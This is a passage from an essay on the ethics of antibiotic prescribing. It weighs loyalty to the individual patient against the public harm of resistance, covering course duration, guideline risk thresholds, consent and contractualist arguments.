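*Tensions in Antibiotic Prescribing* (Metlay, 2002) reports a survey of US doctors on this conflict. Between April and June 2000, Metlay and three colleagues posted questionnaires to 1,600 doctors, and about 53% replied, including 400 generalists and 429 infectious disease specialists. The researchers described a 55-year-old man with uncomplicated pneumonia who could be treated at home, and asked the doctors to rank the antibiotics they would give him. Guidelines at the time endorsed several drugs as equally appropriate. The researchers were most interested in how doctors ranked levofloxacin, a newer drug that met little resistance, against erythromycin, an older one that met more. Choosing erythromycin would help keep levofloxacin effective for later patients.

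Both the generalists and the specialists tended to prefer the newer, broader drugs. When they ranked seven factors in their choice, they put the risk of contributing to resistance last, below cost and ease of use. Yet 82% of the generalists and 94% of the specialists called resistance a major public health problem. The specialists presumably knew more about resistance, but they preferred levofloxacin more strongly than the generalists did. This suggests that education alone may not change prescribing.

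The doctors' stated principles were less one-sided than their choices. Just over half said they weighed the benefit to the patient against the harm to society. More than 80% agreed that newer antibiotics should be kept for patients with drug-resistant bacteria, and that they were more willing to use an older drug in milder infections. A doctor who gave no weight to other people's interests would have little reason to agree that newer drugs should be kept back. Together, the answers suggest that doctors put the patient first once an infection is serious enough, although they might also prefer older drugs in mild infections because there is less to lose if the drugs fail. Doctors who put more emphasis on society's interests had a weaker preference for levofloxacin. However, a questionnaire about an imaginary patient cannot show what doctors did in their own clinics, and about half of the doctors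 approached did not answer.

Interviews help explain the gap. *Balancing the risks to individual and society* (Krockow, Colman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed qualitative studies of antibiotic prescribing for adults in hospitals worldwide, published between 2007 and 2017. Doctors generally thought resistance was serious, but its consequences seemed abstract and distant, and many doubted that changing their own prescribing would achieve anything. The risk to the individual patient was much more vivid, which was a key barrier to restraint. Doctors in low-income countries faced even more uncertainty because of poor laboratories and infection control.

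News coverage probably widens the difference. Fitzpatrick, Tarrant and colleagues (2019), in *Sepsis and Antimicrobial Stewardship*, point out that the media report sepsis, the life-threatening reaction to infection, through personal stories but present resistance as a vague future problem. For the ward patient, both harms are statistical, although this coverage can make the choice look like one between a known victim and a statistic. The doctor does not know whether this patient is one of the six in 100 whom the standard drug might fail. The doctor's promise to the patient still matters, but seeing the patient's face is not a further reason to think the risk is large.

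Some prescribing that looks like loyalty to the patient is self-protection or convenience. The doctors in Krockow and colleagues' review saw broad-spectrum antibiotics as effective and low in risk, but also as an option that took little thought and helped them manage patients' expectations. In *A qualitative study of the factors impacting implementation of the national action plan*, doctors considered the risks and benefits mainly for current patients, but some also prescribed defensively because they feared legal or administrative trouble. General practice prescribers interviewed for *Risks of use and non-use of antibiotics in primary care* usually prescribed in complex or uncertain cases, even though they were prescribing more sparingly overall.

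James Cutrell and James Sanders discuss a case in the AMA Journal of Ethics issue. A hospital doctor orders meropenem, a very broad antibiotic, for an 89-year-old with delirium who might have a urinary infection. A pharmacist points out that the urine test is unremarkable and that the patient has none of the risk factors that would justify such a drug. The doctor refuses to change the order, because a bad outcome "will be my professional responsibility". When the physician in charge of the stewardship programme calls with the same advice, the doctor switches to a narrower drug. The trust argument does not support the first order, since the doctor had no good evidence that meropenem was better for the patient and was worried about being blamed.

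Doctors may also be more loyal to some patients than to others. Basu and Garg (2018), in *Antibiotic prescribing behavior among physicians*, suggest that doctors who give strangers a narrow drug may choose a broad one for family, friends or influential people. They offer no data on how often this happens, but they identify an injustice, because wealthier patients are better placed to press for the drug they want. Their example suggests that a doctor who would not accept the standard drug for a close relative with the same infection and the same 6% risk should ask why the ward patient is getting it.

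### What a patient can reasonably expect

The trust argument depends on what patients trust their doctors to do. Patients can reasonably expect competent care, honest answers and a doctor who will not risk their lives for someone else's benefit, but they can hardly expect the doctor to remove every small risk, however much that harms others. Doctors regularly make one patient wait while they treat a sicker one, and most people would think badly of a doctor who refused to. The professional codes also mention both the public and the patient.

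Doctors can also be wrong about what loyalty to a patient requires. Yen and Cutrell (2021) recall in *Antimicrobial ethicists* that a little over a decade earlier, doctors considered shorter antibiotic courses dangerous and even unethical. Trials have since found that, with few exceptions, shorter courses work as well as longer ones and do patients no more harm.

By next winter, the ward doctor will be treating patients whose infections resist drugs that work today, and they will be just as ill and dependent as the present patient. The doctor has made them no promise yet, which is a reason to give them less weight now, but it does not seem to be a reason to ignore them.

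In *Do We Need to Put Society First?*, Foster and Grundmann argue on behalf of those future patients that halting the rise of resistance may be possible only if some patients go untreated. In their simple model, the health a society gets from antibiotics is *S*(*u*) = *I*(*u*) × *E*(*u*), where *u* is the amount of use, *I* is the benefit to the patients treated if the drugs work fully, and *E* is how effective the drugs remain. As use increases, *E* falls, while *I* rises to a peak and then falls as doctors start treating people who gain nothing. A doctor who thinks only of patients' immediate benefit would aim for the peak of *I*. But the curve is nearly flat there, so a small cut in use barely reduces the benefit to patients, while any gain in *E* helps everyone who still needs treatment. As long as effectiveness is still falling at that point, the best level of use for society is therefore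 lower than the best level for the patients considered one at a time.

The model does not show how much lower. Foster and Grundmann say that the shape of *E* is unknown, and that in the best case moderate use does so little damage that the two levels are close together. They also treat any policy that goes against a patient's interests as a last resort. They consider strictly limiting new and broad drugs, leaving milder infections untreated when they would mostly clear up on their own, and, in the extreme case, keeping some drugs for dangerous infections only. So although they ask whether society should come first, they would start where patients have least to lose.

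The philosopher Justin Oakley reaches a similar position through virtue ethics, in a chapter that Jamrozik and Selgelid summarise in their collection. Oakley argues that a good doctor needs virtues directed at the patient and also virtues directed at the community, including justice, which matter most when an antibiotic would do the patient little good and could do society considerable harm. The doctor also needs the practical wisdom to balance the two and the care to notice biases like those found in the interviews. Oakley expects hospitals and policymakers to make this easier, since doctors' surroundings affect how they prescribe.

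Virtues don't set numerical thresholds, so two good doctors could choose different drugs for the ward patient. In her introduction to the AMA Journal of Ethics issue, Olivia Kates gives the example that one doctor may see moderation in a broad-spectrum oral drug and another in a narrow-spectrum intravenous one. But Oakley's account explains why a doctor who withholds a drug of little benefit need not be a double agent, since patients who want a doctor of good character are already asking for someone who cares about other people.

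Of the three versions, only the threshold withstands these replies. It keeps the part of the trust argument that is hardest to give up, that no benefit to strangers entitles a doctor to put the patient in serious danger. Below the threshold, the doctor can use the marginal rule, with a weight on others that may still be well under 1. The patient's agreement is worth having when the patient can give it, but the threshold must also protect patients who cannot.

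The objection to secrecy still applies, so the doctor should be willing to explain the choice. This would not be difficult with the ward patient. The doctor could say that the standard drug works for most people with this infection, that staff will switch drugs if it fails, and that the hospital holds the broader drug back partly to keep it working for others. The conversation would be much harder for a doctor who had accepted a 1-in-50 risk of death on the patient's behalf.

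## The view that good care and public health rarely conflict

A doctor needs a threshold, or a weight on other people's interests, only when prescribing less is worse for the patient. Johnson, Heriot and Jamrozik (2026), in *Ethics of Antibiotic Course Duration*, argue that for most common, uncomplicated infections a shorter course is no worse for the patient. They think a doctor deciding how long to treat such an infection faces no ethical question, because the same choice is better for the patient and for everyone else.

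Johnson and colleagues give the example of a patient with mild to moderate pneumonia caught outside hospital. The doctor's colleagues usually prescribe ten days of antibiotics, but guidelines now recommend shorter courses. In England, the first choice for mild cases is five days of amoxicillin. The doctor faces the reverse of the ward doctor's dilemma. A short course would spare the patient side effects, but a long one seems better for the public because many doctors learned that stopping early breeds resistance. Johnson and colleagues reply that most resistance arises in bystander bacteria, which are exposed again with every extra dose.

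The marginal rule, *b* > *w* × *h*, shows why this would remove the dilemma. Let A be the long course and B the short one. If the long course cures no more patients and causes more side effects, *b* is below zero. If it also adds to resistance, *h* is above zero. The rule then favours the short course however much weight others are given, so a strict utilitarian and a doctor who cares only about the patient would both prescribe it.

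### Cure, side effects and resistance

The best evidence on cure comes from Johnson and colleagues, who count 14 trials in community-acquired pneumonia that compared three to five days of treatment with five to 14. All of them found similar cure rates. Trials found the same for cellulitis, a skin infection (five or six days against ten to 12), and for complicated urinary infections (five to seven against ten to 14). The longer courses were originally based on little evidence. Doctors tended to prescribe in multiples of five or seven days, and early American pneumonia guidelines reportedly stated that there were no known controlled trials on how long to treat. Versions after 2000 dropped that statement but kept the recommended duration.

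The pneumonia trials tested for non-inferiority, meaning they checked that the short course was not worse by more than a preset margin. With a margin of ten percentage points, a common choice, a single trial could miss a real loss of a few cures per 100 patients. Fourteen trials with similar results make such a loss much less likely.

A bigger limitation is that only patients who were already stable were randomised. *Antibiotic stewardship must overcome deeply held dogma* describes a trial that compared three days of antibiotics with eight. All the patients first received three days of a beta-lactam, the class that includes penicillin. The researchers then randomised the stable patients to five more days of antibiotics or a placebo. The result is a good reason to stop on day three if the patient is recovering, but it gives no guidance for a patient who is still unstable. *A 5-day antibiotic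 stewardship target for uncomplicated community-acquired pneumonia* reports a similar condition in American guidelines, under which five days is adequate for uncomplicated cases that are improving. A doctor who writes the whole prescription at the first visit does not yet know whether the patient will improve in time.

The evidence on side effects is weaker. One study that Johnson and colleagues cite linked every ten extra days of antibiotics to a 3% higher risk of side effects, including gut, skin, kidney and heart problems. If that means three percentage points, cutting five days from a course would spare about one patient in 67 a side effect. *Navigating antibiotic therapy in acute cholangitis*, a review of treatment for infected bile ducts, cites a 4% rise for each extra day.

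Randomised trials in bloodstream infections are less conclusive. *Antimicrobial treatment for 7 versus 14 days in patients with bacteremia* pooled several of them and found adverse events in 27.0% of patients treated for seven days and 30.2% of those treated for 14, a difference that could be due to chance. Rates of *C. difficile* infection were similar, at 1.6% and 1.8%. A second pooled analysis, *Antibiotic treatment for 7 days versus 14 days in patients*, also found no clear difference in kidney injury, diarrhoea or rash. A shorter course probably harms the patient less, but the gain for any one patient is small.

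Johnson and colleagues are most cautious about resistance, saying there is "not yet enough evidence to make certain claims" that shorter courses reduce resistance in the body's bystander bacteria for many common infections. They still expect a reduction because those bacteria are exposed to the drug for less time. The cholangitis review cites a study in which each extra day of a beta-lactam raised the rate at which resistant organisms emerged by 4%, which would compound to about 22% over five days.

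A doctor who prescribes a short antibiotic course for pneumonia does not need proof that it reduces resistance. The public has no reason to prefer a longer course unless the short one increases resistance, and Johnson and colleagues find no data to support the old belief that it does. But there is still no good estimate of how much resistance a health service would prevent by shortening courses.

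If antibiotic courses keep getting shorter, they will eventually cure fewer people. Johnson and colleagues want trials of even shorter courses, and think researchers may ethically risk lower cure rates if they monitor participants closely. Such trials could find the length below which patients start to do worse. A doctor who wanted to prescribe a course shorter than that would again have to weigh the patient's interests against the public's.

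### Replies from other ethicists

The American Journal of Bioethics published both the article and replies to it. One Health Trust (2026), a public health research organisation, summarises one reply about low- and middle-income countries. Tests there may be scarce or slow, and patients may find it hard to return, so a doctor may prescribe a longer course to guard against a wrong diagnosis or a treatment failure that nobody would see. The reply's argument is that unnecessary antibiotics do contribute to resistance, but long courses should not be dismissed as bad prescribing. Its recommendation is that health systems reduce doctors' uncertainty through better tests, services, guidelines and training.

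Johnson and colleagues consider a milder version of this problem, in which a doctor prescribes five days instead of three to avoid calling the patient back. They answer that longer courses do not usually make patients safer. This answer is good for patients like those in the trials, but weaker for a patient who may still be unstable on day three and cannot see a doctor. Johnson and colleagues also suggest letting patients judge whether they need a second short course and order it without another appointment, which would help only patients who can reach a pharmacy.

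They accept other exceptions too, such as abscesses and infected joint replacements, which often need surgery as well as antibiotics. They do not think a doctor is biased for giving a lot of weight to a small risk that undertreatment will be catastrophic. They also want doctors to be able to choose from a range of treatment durations, since a single fixed length would leave no room for judgement about the individual.

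In *Two Sides of 'Shorter is Better' Antibiotic Stewardship*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd objects that the duty should not fall on doctors alone. He argues that anyone who communicates about, studies or reviews antibiotic decisions may have similar obligations.

Patients' beliefs give some support to this objection. Nautilus' *Everything you believe about taking a full course of antibiotics* reports a survey of more than 1,400 adults in which nearly 90% said it was always best to finish the course, and about 60% preferred a longer course for an illness like pneumonia. A patient who believes this may think a three-day prescription is second-rate care. The doctor would then lose some of the patient's trust by giving the better treatment, unless there was time to explain it.

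Doctors also have their own interests. Johnson and colleagues quote a hospital consultant who was questioned in a coroner's court about why staff had stopped a patient's antibiotics. A short course may not feel safer to the doctor, even if it is better for both the patient and the public.

### The patient's own next infection

Patients have a further reason to want restraint, because resistance often harms the person who took the drug. Jamrozik and Heriot argue that where resistant bacteria do not spread easily, the tragedy of the commons may describe one person's antibiotic use over a lifetime better than it describes a whole population's. If a patient takes an unnecessary course this year, the drug may not work for them next year.

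Stracy, Snitser and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing treatment-induced emergence of antibiotic resistance in bacterial infections*, measured the risk that a treated infection returns resistant to the drug, and used machine learning to look for ways to reduce it. The study covered 140,349 urinary infections and 7,365 wound infections in the records of Maccabi Healthcare Services in Israel, each treated with a single antibiotic. Even when the drug worked against the original bacteria, 9.2% of the urinary infections and 5.1% of the wound infections came back within four weeks. Treatment made a urinary infection less likely to return, but more likely to return with bacteria that resisted the drug. Based on the study's counts, this kind of resistant recurrence followed about 3% of treated urinary infections.

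To find out where the resistance came from, the researchers sequenced the genomes of 1,113 bacterial samples from 510 patients with recurrent urinary infections. In 93% of the *E. coli* infections that gained resistance, a different strain had replaced the first one. The new strain probably came from bacteria the patient already carried. Patients whose earlier infections had resisted a drug were therefore more likely to have a resistant recurrence after taking it, and the link was still detectable four years later. This history makes it easier to predict which patients are at risk than it would be if the original bacteria had mutated.

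For each antibiotic, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimated the risk of a resistant recurrence from the patient's age, sex, pregnancy status, past test results and, for urinary infections, catheter use. They trained the models on earlier infections and tested them on later ones. In 77% of the later urinary infections, another drug would also have worked and had a lower predicted risk of a resistant recurrence than the doctor's choice. Always choosing the lowest-risk drug would have cut the overall risk by 70% for urinary infections and 74% for wounds. If the starting risk is about 3%, the cut for urinary infections would spare about two patients in 100 a resistant recurrence.

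Doctors may have had good reasons for their choices, such as cost or side effects. Stracy and colleagues therefore also tested a version that used each drug exactly as often as the doctors had and changed only which patients received it. This still cut the risk by 48% for both kinds of infection. The result is attractive for patients and the public because it would mean fewer resistant infections without more use of any drug.

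These figures are predictions from past records, and a trial might find smaller benefits. The models also chose among drugs that laboratory tests had shown to work against the infection, but a ward doctor has to choose before those results arrive.

A patient's interest in avoiding resistance can also conflict with the public's. The drug least likely to leave a patient with a resistant infection may be one that few bacteria resist yet, and hospitals hold such drugs back for that reason. Stracy and colleagues compared antibiotics that doctors already prescribed often. A tool that also tried to minimize each patient's risk of a resistant infection, but could choose meropenem, might recommend it for far too many people.

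### When the interests agree and when they don't

Treating an infection means deciding whether to start antibiotics, which drug to use, when to switch to a narrower one and when to stop. The patient's and the public's interests may conflict on one of these decisions and agree on the rest.

Good care and public health are most clearly aligned when an antibiotic does the patient no good. Jamrozik and Heriot say this is true of almost a third of antibiotic prescriptions outside hospital. For example, older people in care homes can have bacteria in their urine without any symptoms. *Antibiotics versus no treatment for asymptomatic bacteriuria* pooled trials of such residents and found that antibiotics did not improve survival but caused more side effects. Only 303 people took part in the trials that counted side effects, so the size of the increase is very uncertain.

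Children with common illnesses are a slightly harder case. Imperial College London's *Telling the truth about antibiotics* reports evidence of "very limited clinical effectiveness" for antibiotics in general practice for acute childhood illness. Some parents who go without antibiotics for their child may therefore be giving up a small benefit. The paper calls for doctors to explain the benefits and harms to parents openly, which takes time in the consultation.

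Overlong courses are common too. Johnson and colleagues say that 70% or more of antibiotic courses for respiratory infections in the US, and about 80% in the UK, are longer than guidelines recommend. But the US figure comes from a study of hospital patients with uncomplicated pneumonia only. McCarthy, Wolford and colleagues (2023), in *Length of antibiotic therapy among adults aged ≥65 years hospitalized*, report that study's result as 71% among patients aged 65 and over in 2012–2013.

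The British figure comes from *Duration of antibiotic treatment for common infections in English primary care* (Pouwels, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019), a study of 931,015 consultations that ended in an antibiotic prescription. More than 80% of courses for coughs and ear infections exceeded the recommended five days. For pneumonia, Johnson and colleagues' example, only 8.1% exceeded the seven days that guidelines then recommended. The share would presumably be higher against today's five-day standard.

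About half the courses were too long, based on the sum of the study's counts for all 13 conditions. The share rises to 71% if five days is enough for a sore throat, as later guidance recommends. The excess was usually modest, with a median of two days among the overlong courses for coughs. It totalled 1.3 million days, or about 1.4 days per prescription. Other courses were shorter than recommended, including 32% of those for bladder infections in men.

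More than 60% of the excess days were for coughs and bronchitis, which are usually viral, so many of those patients probably needed no antibiotic. Brad Spellberg, the doctor who coined the phrase "shorter is better", argues in CIDRAP News' *Antibiotic stewardship, data, and uncertainty* that such patients are still better off with three days than 14. Shorter courses therefore help even when doctors cannot tell who needs treatment.

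These everyday prescriptions matter because most antibiotic use happens outside hospital. Jamrozik and Heriot think most of the resistance that antibiotics cause probably arises there too, from widespread use for mild conditions. Patel, Buckel and colleagues (2023) report in *Excess Antibiotic Therapy for 5 Common Conditions in Primary Care* that skin, ear, sinus, lung and uncomplicated urinary infections account for most outpatient prescriptions in the US. They add that most outpatient conditions need five days of treatment or less. So Johnson and colleagues are probably right that, in general practice, patients seldom lose much from restraint.

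Pneumonia is a less typical example in hospital. *A Novel Risk-Adjusted Metric to Compare Hospitals on Their Antibiotic Prescribing* found that patients with uncomplicated pneumonia made up 5.5% of inpatients who received antibiotics. If doctors treat 71% of these patients for too long, they overtreat about 4% of all inpatients on antibiotics. Other infections add to the total, but hospital doctors also face more decisions in which restraint could be dangerous.

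The conflict is clearest in the first hours of a severe infection. *Using Machine Learning to Predict Antimicrobial Resistance* cites a study of more than a thousand critically ill patients with gram-negative bacteria in the blood. The study attributed a fourfold increase in mortality to failure to give an effective drug within six hours of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. PulmCCM's *Should intensivists prescribe fewer antibiotics?* argues that broad antibiotics are almost always justifiable in the first 24 to 48 hours of critical illness, even if the chance of infection is only 5–10%. At those odds, doctors would treat nine to 19 uninfected people for every infected one. Treatment may be the right choice for each patient, but some of the harm it does falls on other people.

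The conflict usually eases as the patient recovers or test results arrive. PulmCCM favours narrowing or stopping treatment as soon as appropriate, mainly for the patient's sake. In *Association between in-hospital antibiotic use and long-term outcomes in critically ill patients*, adults who took antibiotics for longer developed secondary infections sooner and were no more likely to survive the year. The study was observational, so the longer courses may partly reflect more serious illness.

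The ward patient's case falls between septic shock and the overlong course for a cough. Withholding the extended-spectrum drug probably does this patient little harm, but the course-length trials can't rule out harm because they compared durations, not standard drugs with broader ones. Hospital prescriptions like this one are hard to count because records show which drug a patient received, but usually not how a patient given the broader drug would have done on the standard one.

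Shorter courses also make the first choice of drug more important. A complicated urinary infection may need only five to seven days of treatment, but a culture can take four or five days to reveal a multidrug-resistant organism. By then, a patient on a five-day course would have taken nearly all of it.

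## The view that the trade-off should be settled in advance, by policy

Starting every patient with a suspected infection on the broadest antibiotics, then switching to narrower ones when the culture result arrived, would soon make bacteria resistant to the broadest drugs too. So hospitals already start patients with moderate and even severe infections on less than the maximum treatment, usually without asking them. In 2012 Leibovici, Paul and Ezra argued that, since someone has to make this trade-off, it should be settled in advance for everyone, through guidelines and decision tools.

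### The rights of future patients

Leibovici, Paul and Ezra see two ethical problems in current practice. Doctors put a present patient in slightly more danger to benefit people nobody can yet identify, and they do it without the patient's consent. On the first problem, the three argue that future patients have a right not to be harmed. Since those patients cannot speak for themselves, doctors must defend their rights and balance them against the present patient's. The three think it convenient to strike that balance collectively.

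This answers part of the trust argument. A defence lawyer can focus entirely on a client's interests because the court also has a prosecutor and a judge. On a ward, nobody argues for the person who will catch a resistant strain next year, so a doctor who thinks only of the patient leaves that person out. A committee can at least discuss the interests of both.

Leibovici, Paul and Ezra weigh the right to come to no harm against other rights and, when discussing consent, refer to a right to "less harm". Taken strictly, a right to no harm would forbid nearly all antibiotic treatment, since any course might promote resistance that hurts somebody. Their less strict version gives policymakers a reason to consider future patients, but doesn't establish how much weight those patients should get.

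Guidelines already make this trade-off, though not always openly. American guidelines once allowed doctors to treat pneumonia with a macrolide alone as long as fewer than 25% of local *Streptococcus pneumoniae* were resistant to it. Millar's *Constraining the use of antibiotics* (2012) cites an estimate that this policy allowed about one avoidable death for every 100 people treated that way.

### A weight that falls as the patient gets sicker

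Economists often give later harms less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a death ten years from now counts as 0.74 of a death today. Leibovici, Paul and Ezra accept that a discount would give present patients some priority, but they object that it does not account for the immediate plight of a patient with a very severe infection. The discount depends only on when future patients are harmed, so it is the same whether the present patient has a mild urinary infection or septic shock.

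Another reason to be wary of a discount is that a tool can allow for possible new treatments by lowering its estimate of the harm, *h*, without treating later lives as less important. Lambregts, Rump and colleagues (2021) note in *Antimicrobial guidelines in clinical practice* that some people favour a discount partly because such treatments may appear.

Leibovici, Paul and Ezra would instead let the balance between present and future patients depend on how ill the present patient is. In the marginal rule, the fixed weight on others becomes *w*(*m*), where *m* is the patient's risk of death and the weight falls as *m* rises. The tool recommends the broader drug when

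*b* > *w*(*m*) × *h*

Suppose the policy gives harm to other people a weight of 0.8 for the ward patient and 0.2 for a patient in septic shock. On the invented figures used earlier, giving the broader drug to 1,000 ward patients saves one of them and causes two deaths among other people. Weighted at 0.8, those two deaths count as 1.6, which is more than the one life saved, so the ward patient gets the standard drug.

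For septic shock, a guideline on complicated urinary infections provides data for estimating the benefit of the broader drug. Trautner, Cortés-Penfield and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Practice Guideline by Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA)*, pooled seven observational studies and found that patients whose first drug did not work had 1.56 times the odds of dying. If 40 in 100 patients in septic shock die even with an effective first drug, about 51 in 100 would die without one. At the same 6% risk of a resistant organism, the broader drug would prevent between six and seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The weighted harm is only 0.4, so this patient gets the broader drug.

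But a weight of 0.8 or 1 would have led to the same choice. Sicker patients gain more from coverage, so *b* already reflects how ill they are. Lowering *w* as well counts severity twice, and it changes the decision only for very ill patients who have little to gain. If the patient in septic shock had a 1% risk of a resistant organism, the broader drug would save about 1.1 patients per 1,000, almost the same benefit as for the ward patient. Both would get the standard drug under a constant weight of 0.8, but the patient in shock would get the broader one under the falling weight.

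One defence of treating them differently is that people have a stronger claim to help the worse off they are, even when the help does no more good. But a stranger who dies next year of an infection that no available drug can treat will be just as badly off then. Another defence is that in septic shock the doctor may get no chance to correct a mistake. That is a good reason to estimate *b* generously, which a tool can do without changing *w*. So the case for a falling weight is fairly weak when the harm to others is also death. It is stronger when resistance mostly gives other people longer illnesses, because the present patient then has more at stake than they do.

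### What one guideline tolerates

The IDSA guideline also makes treatment depend on severity, but largely through a fixed limit on risk. The panel judged that the choice of first drug should add no more than one percentage point to a sepsis patient's risk of death. It then worked out what share of the likely bacteria the drug must work against. The table applies the panel's odds ratio to round figures for the risk of death.

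| Patient's condition | Deaths per 100 if the first drug works | Extra deaths per 100 if it does not | Coverage the panel suggests | Extra deaths per 100 at that coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sepsis | 5 | 2.6 | No figure | – |
| Sepsis without shock | 10 | 4.8 | At least 80% | Up to 1.0 |
| Septic shock | 40 | 11.0 | At least 90% | Up to 1.1 |

The tolerated risk is almost the same in both kinds of sepsis. Patients in shock need better coverage because a mismatch is more dangerous for them, which explains the difference without any change in the weight given to other people. The same limit would permit a drug for patients without sepsis that failed against nearly four in ten of the bacteria, so it offers them little protection.

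For those patients the panel openly puts more value on stewardship. It prefers several other groups of drugs to carbapenems, the very broad class that includes meropenem. For patients with sepsis, the panel adds carbapenems to the preferred drugs and leaves stewardship until the culture result arrives. This part of the guideline does resemble a policy of giving stewardship less weight as illness becomes more severe.

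Under this policy the ward patient, who does not have sepsis, would not normally start on meropenem. The doctor could still choose cefepime, which is on the preferred list. Even when the trade-off is settled in advance, different committees may settle it differently. In the INSPIRE trials, cefepime counted as an extended-spectrum drug, and a 6% risk would have triggered a prompt against it.

The panel estimated an odds ratio of 1.56 but acknowledges that the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.99, which would mean no added danger, to 2.46. Trautner and colleagues think the estimate is probably too high because their method left out studies that had found no link. They chose the limit of 1 in 100 by consensus, without direct research on what patients or clinicians value. Trautner (2026) was still presenting the same thresholds in February 2026.

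Doctors had already given similar figures in *Empiric Antibiotic Treatment Thresholds for Serious Bacterial Infections* (Cressman, MacFadden and colleagues, 2018), which surveyed 238 Canadian hospital doctors on the lowest coverage they would accept. The median answer was 80% for mild sepsis and 90% for severe sepsis, yet the doctors estimated that the drugs they usually chose gave about 90% coverage in both. They were therefore aiming higher than they thought necessary in mild sepsis, where a guideline could require more restraint without pushing them below their own minimum.

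### Does the patient get a say?

Leibovici, Paul and Ezra admit that none of this solves the problem of consent. The only solution they see is to argue that future patients' right to less harm outweighs the present patient's right to share in the decision.

The rights of future patients can justify limiting a patient's choice of drug, but they don't justify keeping the patient uninformed about the limit. If every patient could insist on the broadest drug, the policy would collapse and future patients would suffer. Telling patients what the hospital does, and why, doesn't cause antibiotic resistance. It takes some time, and a few patients will argue or ask for something stronger, but the hospital can listen and still refuse.

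Mertz and Mertz (2012), in the published reply *Comment on*, object that Leibovici, Paul and Ezra use the four standard principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice) but also use cost-effectiveness analysis and defend it on utilitarian grounds. Mertz and Mertz think the two ethical theories exclude each other because none of the four principles may become absolute, whereas utilitarianism has only one principle and values autonomy only for its effects.

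Some utilitarians count people's moral preferences as part of their welfare. Mertz and Mertz point out that if many people want to live under a health system that always asks for consent, current stewardship could be wrong even by utilitarian standards. They also think the four principles can handle life-threatening infections without a special exception, because the duty to avoid harm would weigh more in those cases.

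They suggest three ways to reconcile restraint with patients' autonomy. Patients might consent tacitly, as people in a teaching hospital accept treatment from junior doctors. Patients who understood the reasons might agree to less than maximal treatment. And respect for autonomy has never obliged doctors to provide whatever a patient wants, so a hospital may reserve a scarce drug for those who need it most.

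Tacit consent is the weakest of these arguments. People can consent tacitly only to what they know about, and a patient can more easily notice that a doctor is young than that the hospital is holding back a drug. Mertz and Mertz would not extend the argument to life-threatening infections. The argument about scarce drugs is much better, since a right to refuse treatment does not include a right to demand it, but it still gives no reason to hide the policy.

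Mertz and Mertz called for studies of whether informed patients would agree. The evidence so far is encouraging but limited. Lambregts and colleagues held two meetings at which doctors, other professionals, and patient and citizen representatives debated real hospital policies. Everyone agreed that hospitals may and should restrict patients' autonomy over empirical treatment to protect future patients, even at some risk of irreversible damage. The risk they would accept depended on the severity of the illness. The participants had received background information and joined a discussion led by a medical ethicist, so their answers may differ from those of a feverish patient who has just heard about the policy.

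Swedish focus groups in *An Effort Worth Making* were more ambivalent. Participants tended to put society's needs first, but they worried that doctors might then withhold treatment from some patients, perhaps with fatal results. One asked, "Who decides whom should be given antibiotics or not?" Someone who asks this may accept a limit on treatment but still want to know who set it. None of this research shows whether patients would want to hear about the policy while they are ill.

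### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

Millar offers a different basis for policy, without adding up harms. He draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, in which an act is wrong if people looking for shared principles could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person's objection counts separately, so many small benefits cannot outweigh a serious harm to one person. The number of people affected matters mainly as a tie-breaker, when the harms on each side are comparable.

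On this view, nobody could reasonably reject using antibiotics to prevent a substantial risk of irretrievable harm, such as death, to patients or their contacts. But people who will need a working drug to survive could reasonably reject using antibiotics for small or short-lived benefits, to suit the preferences of relatives or staff, or in dying patients whose outcome the drugs will not change. Someone who dies of a resistant infection has a far stronger complaint than someone who coughs for an extra two days. Millar thinks it is enough to know that some people will suffer such harm, without having to put a value on it.

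Before falling ill, most people could accept a policy that limits antibiotic prescribing, because a patient who goes without an antibiotic today may need one that works later. This makes the policy seem more like insurance than a sacrifice for strangers. The comparison is less convincing for an 85-year-old, who bears the risk now and may not live long enough to benefit.

Contractualism has difficulty with small risks because almost any patient has some remote chance of dying for want of an antibiotic, and could cite it to reject almost any restriction. Millar therefore sets a limit, counting restrictions as reasonable when the extra risk to the patient is comparable to the risks people accept in everyday life. His guide is the UK's Health and Safety Executive, which treats a 1 in 10,000 risk of death as tolerable when others impose it and 1 in 1,000 when people consent to it. He suggests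 that the limit for antibiotics lies somewhere in that range, and wants guidelines to state it openly after research and public debate.

These limits are much stricter than the IDSA panel's 1 in 100. Millar considers a 1% death rate from a weaker pneumonia drug almost certainly unacceptable when a better treatment is available. If the standard drug carries an invented extra risk of 1 in 1,000 for the ward patient, it is just tolerable if the patient agrees to it, but ten times over the limit if the hospital imposes it. So consent could decide which drug is right, whereas Leibovici, Paul and Ezra accept overriding the need for consent.

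Millar's approach makes it easy to rule out trivial uses of antibiotics, but it is less helpful when both sides face a small risk of death. If only the actual outcome matters, the ward patient who dies because they didn't get the broader drug and the stranger who dies of resistance have equally strong complaints. The choice then depends on how many people would die on each side, so a committee still needs an estimate of *h*.

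### Borrowing limits from medical research

Rid, Littmann and Buyx look for the limit in a part of medicine that has already debated it. Researchers routinely expose volunteers to small risks for the sake of future patients, for example by taking extra blood samples or biopsies. If that is acceptable, they argue, comparable risks from restricting antibiotics should be acceptable too. Their framework asks policymakers to

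1. show that the restriction is likely to slow resistance, and keep studying its effects
2. identify how patients' care would change
3. estimate the risks to patients and reduce them
4. count the benefits to patients, such as fewer side effects
5. ask whether a doctor devoted only to the patient would advise against the restriction
6. judge whether any remaining risk is small enough, and in proportion to the public benefit.

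The fifth step separates real conflicts from apparent ones. If such a doctor would be indifferent between the two drugs for the ward patient, the policy imposes no net risk and needs no special defence. If the doctor would prefer the broader drug, the sixth step applies. Research ethics requires that serious harm be very unlikely for people who do not consent. A 1 in 1,000 risk of death would be hard to justify under that limit. With consent, the limit could be higher, as it is for adults who volunteer for research.

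The third step would require hospitals to give free treatment to patients who suffered serious harm under the policy and to compensate them for any lasting injury, a duty that other proposals tend to overlook. This seems fair because those patients suffer for everyone else's benefit, but a hospital could rarely prove which deaths or injuries the broader drug would have prevented.

Whether a policy stays within a risk limit depends largely on how a committee classifies harm. Rid, Littmann and Buyx consider a hypothetical policy of delaying or withholding antibiotics for lower respiratory infections. They cite a risk of up to 10% for pneumonia or empyema (pus around the lung), call both "moderate" harms, and conclude that the policy probably stays within the limit for minimal risk. Many patients would call pneumonia serious, and a 10% chance of serious harm would far exceed that limit.

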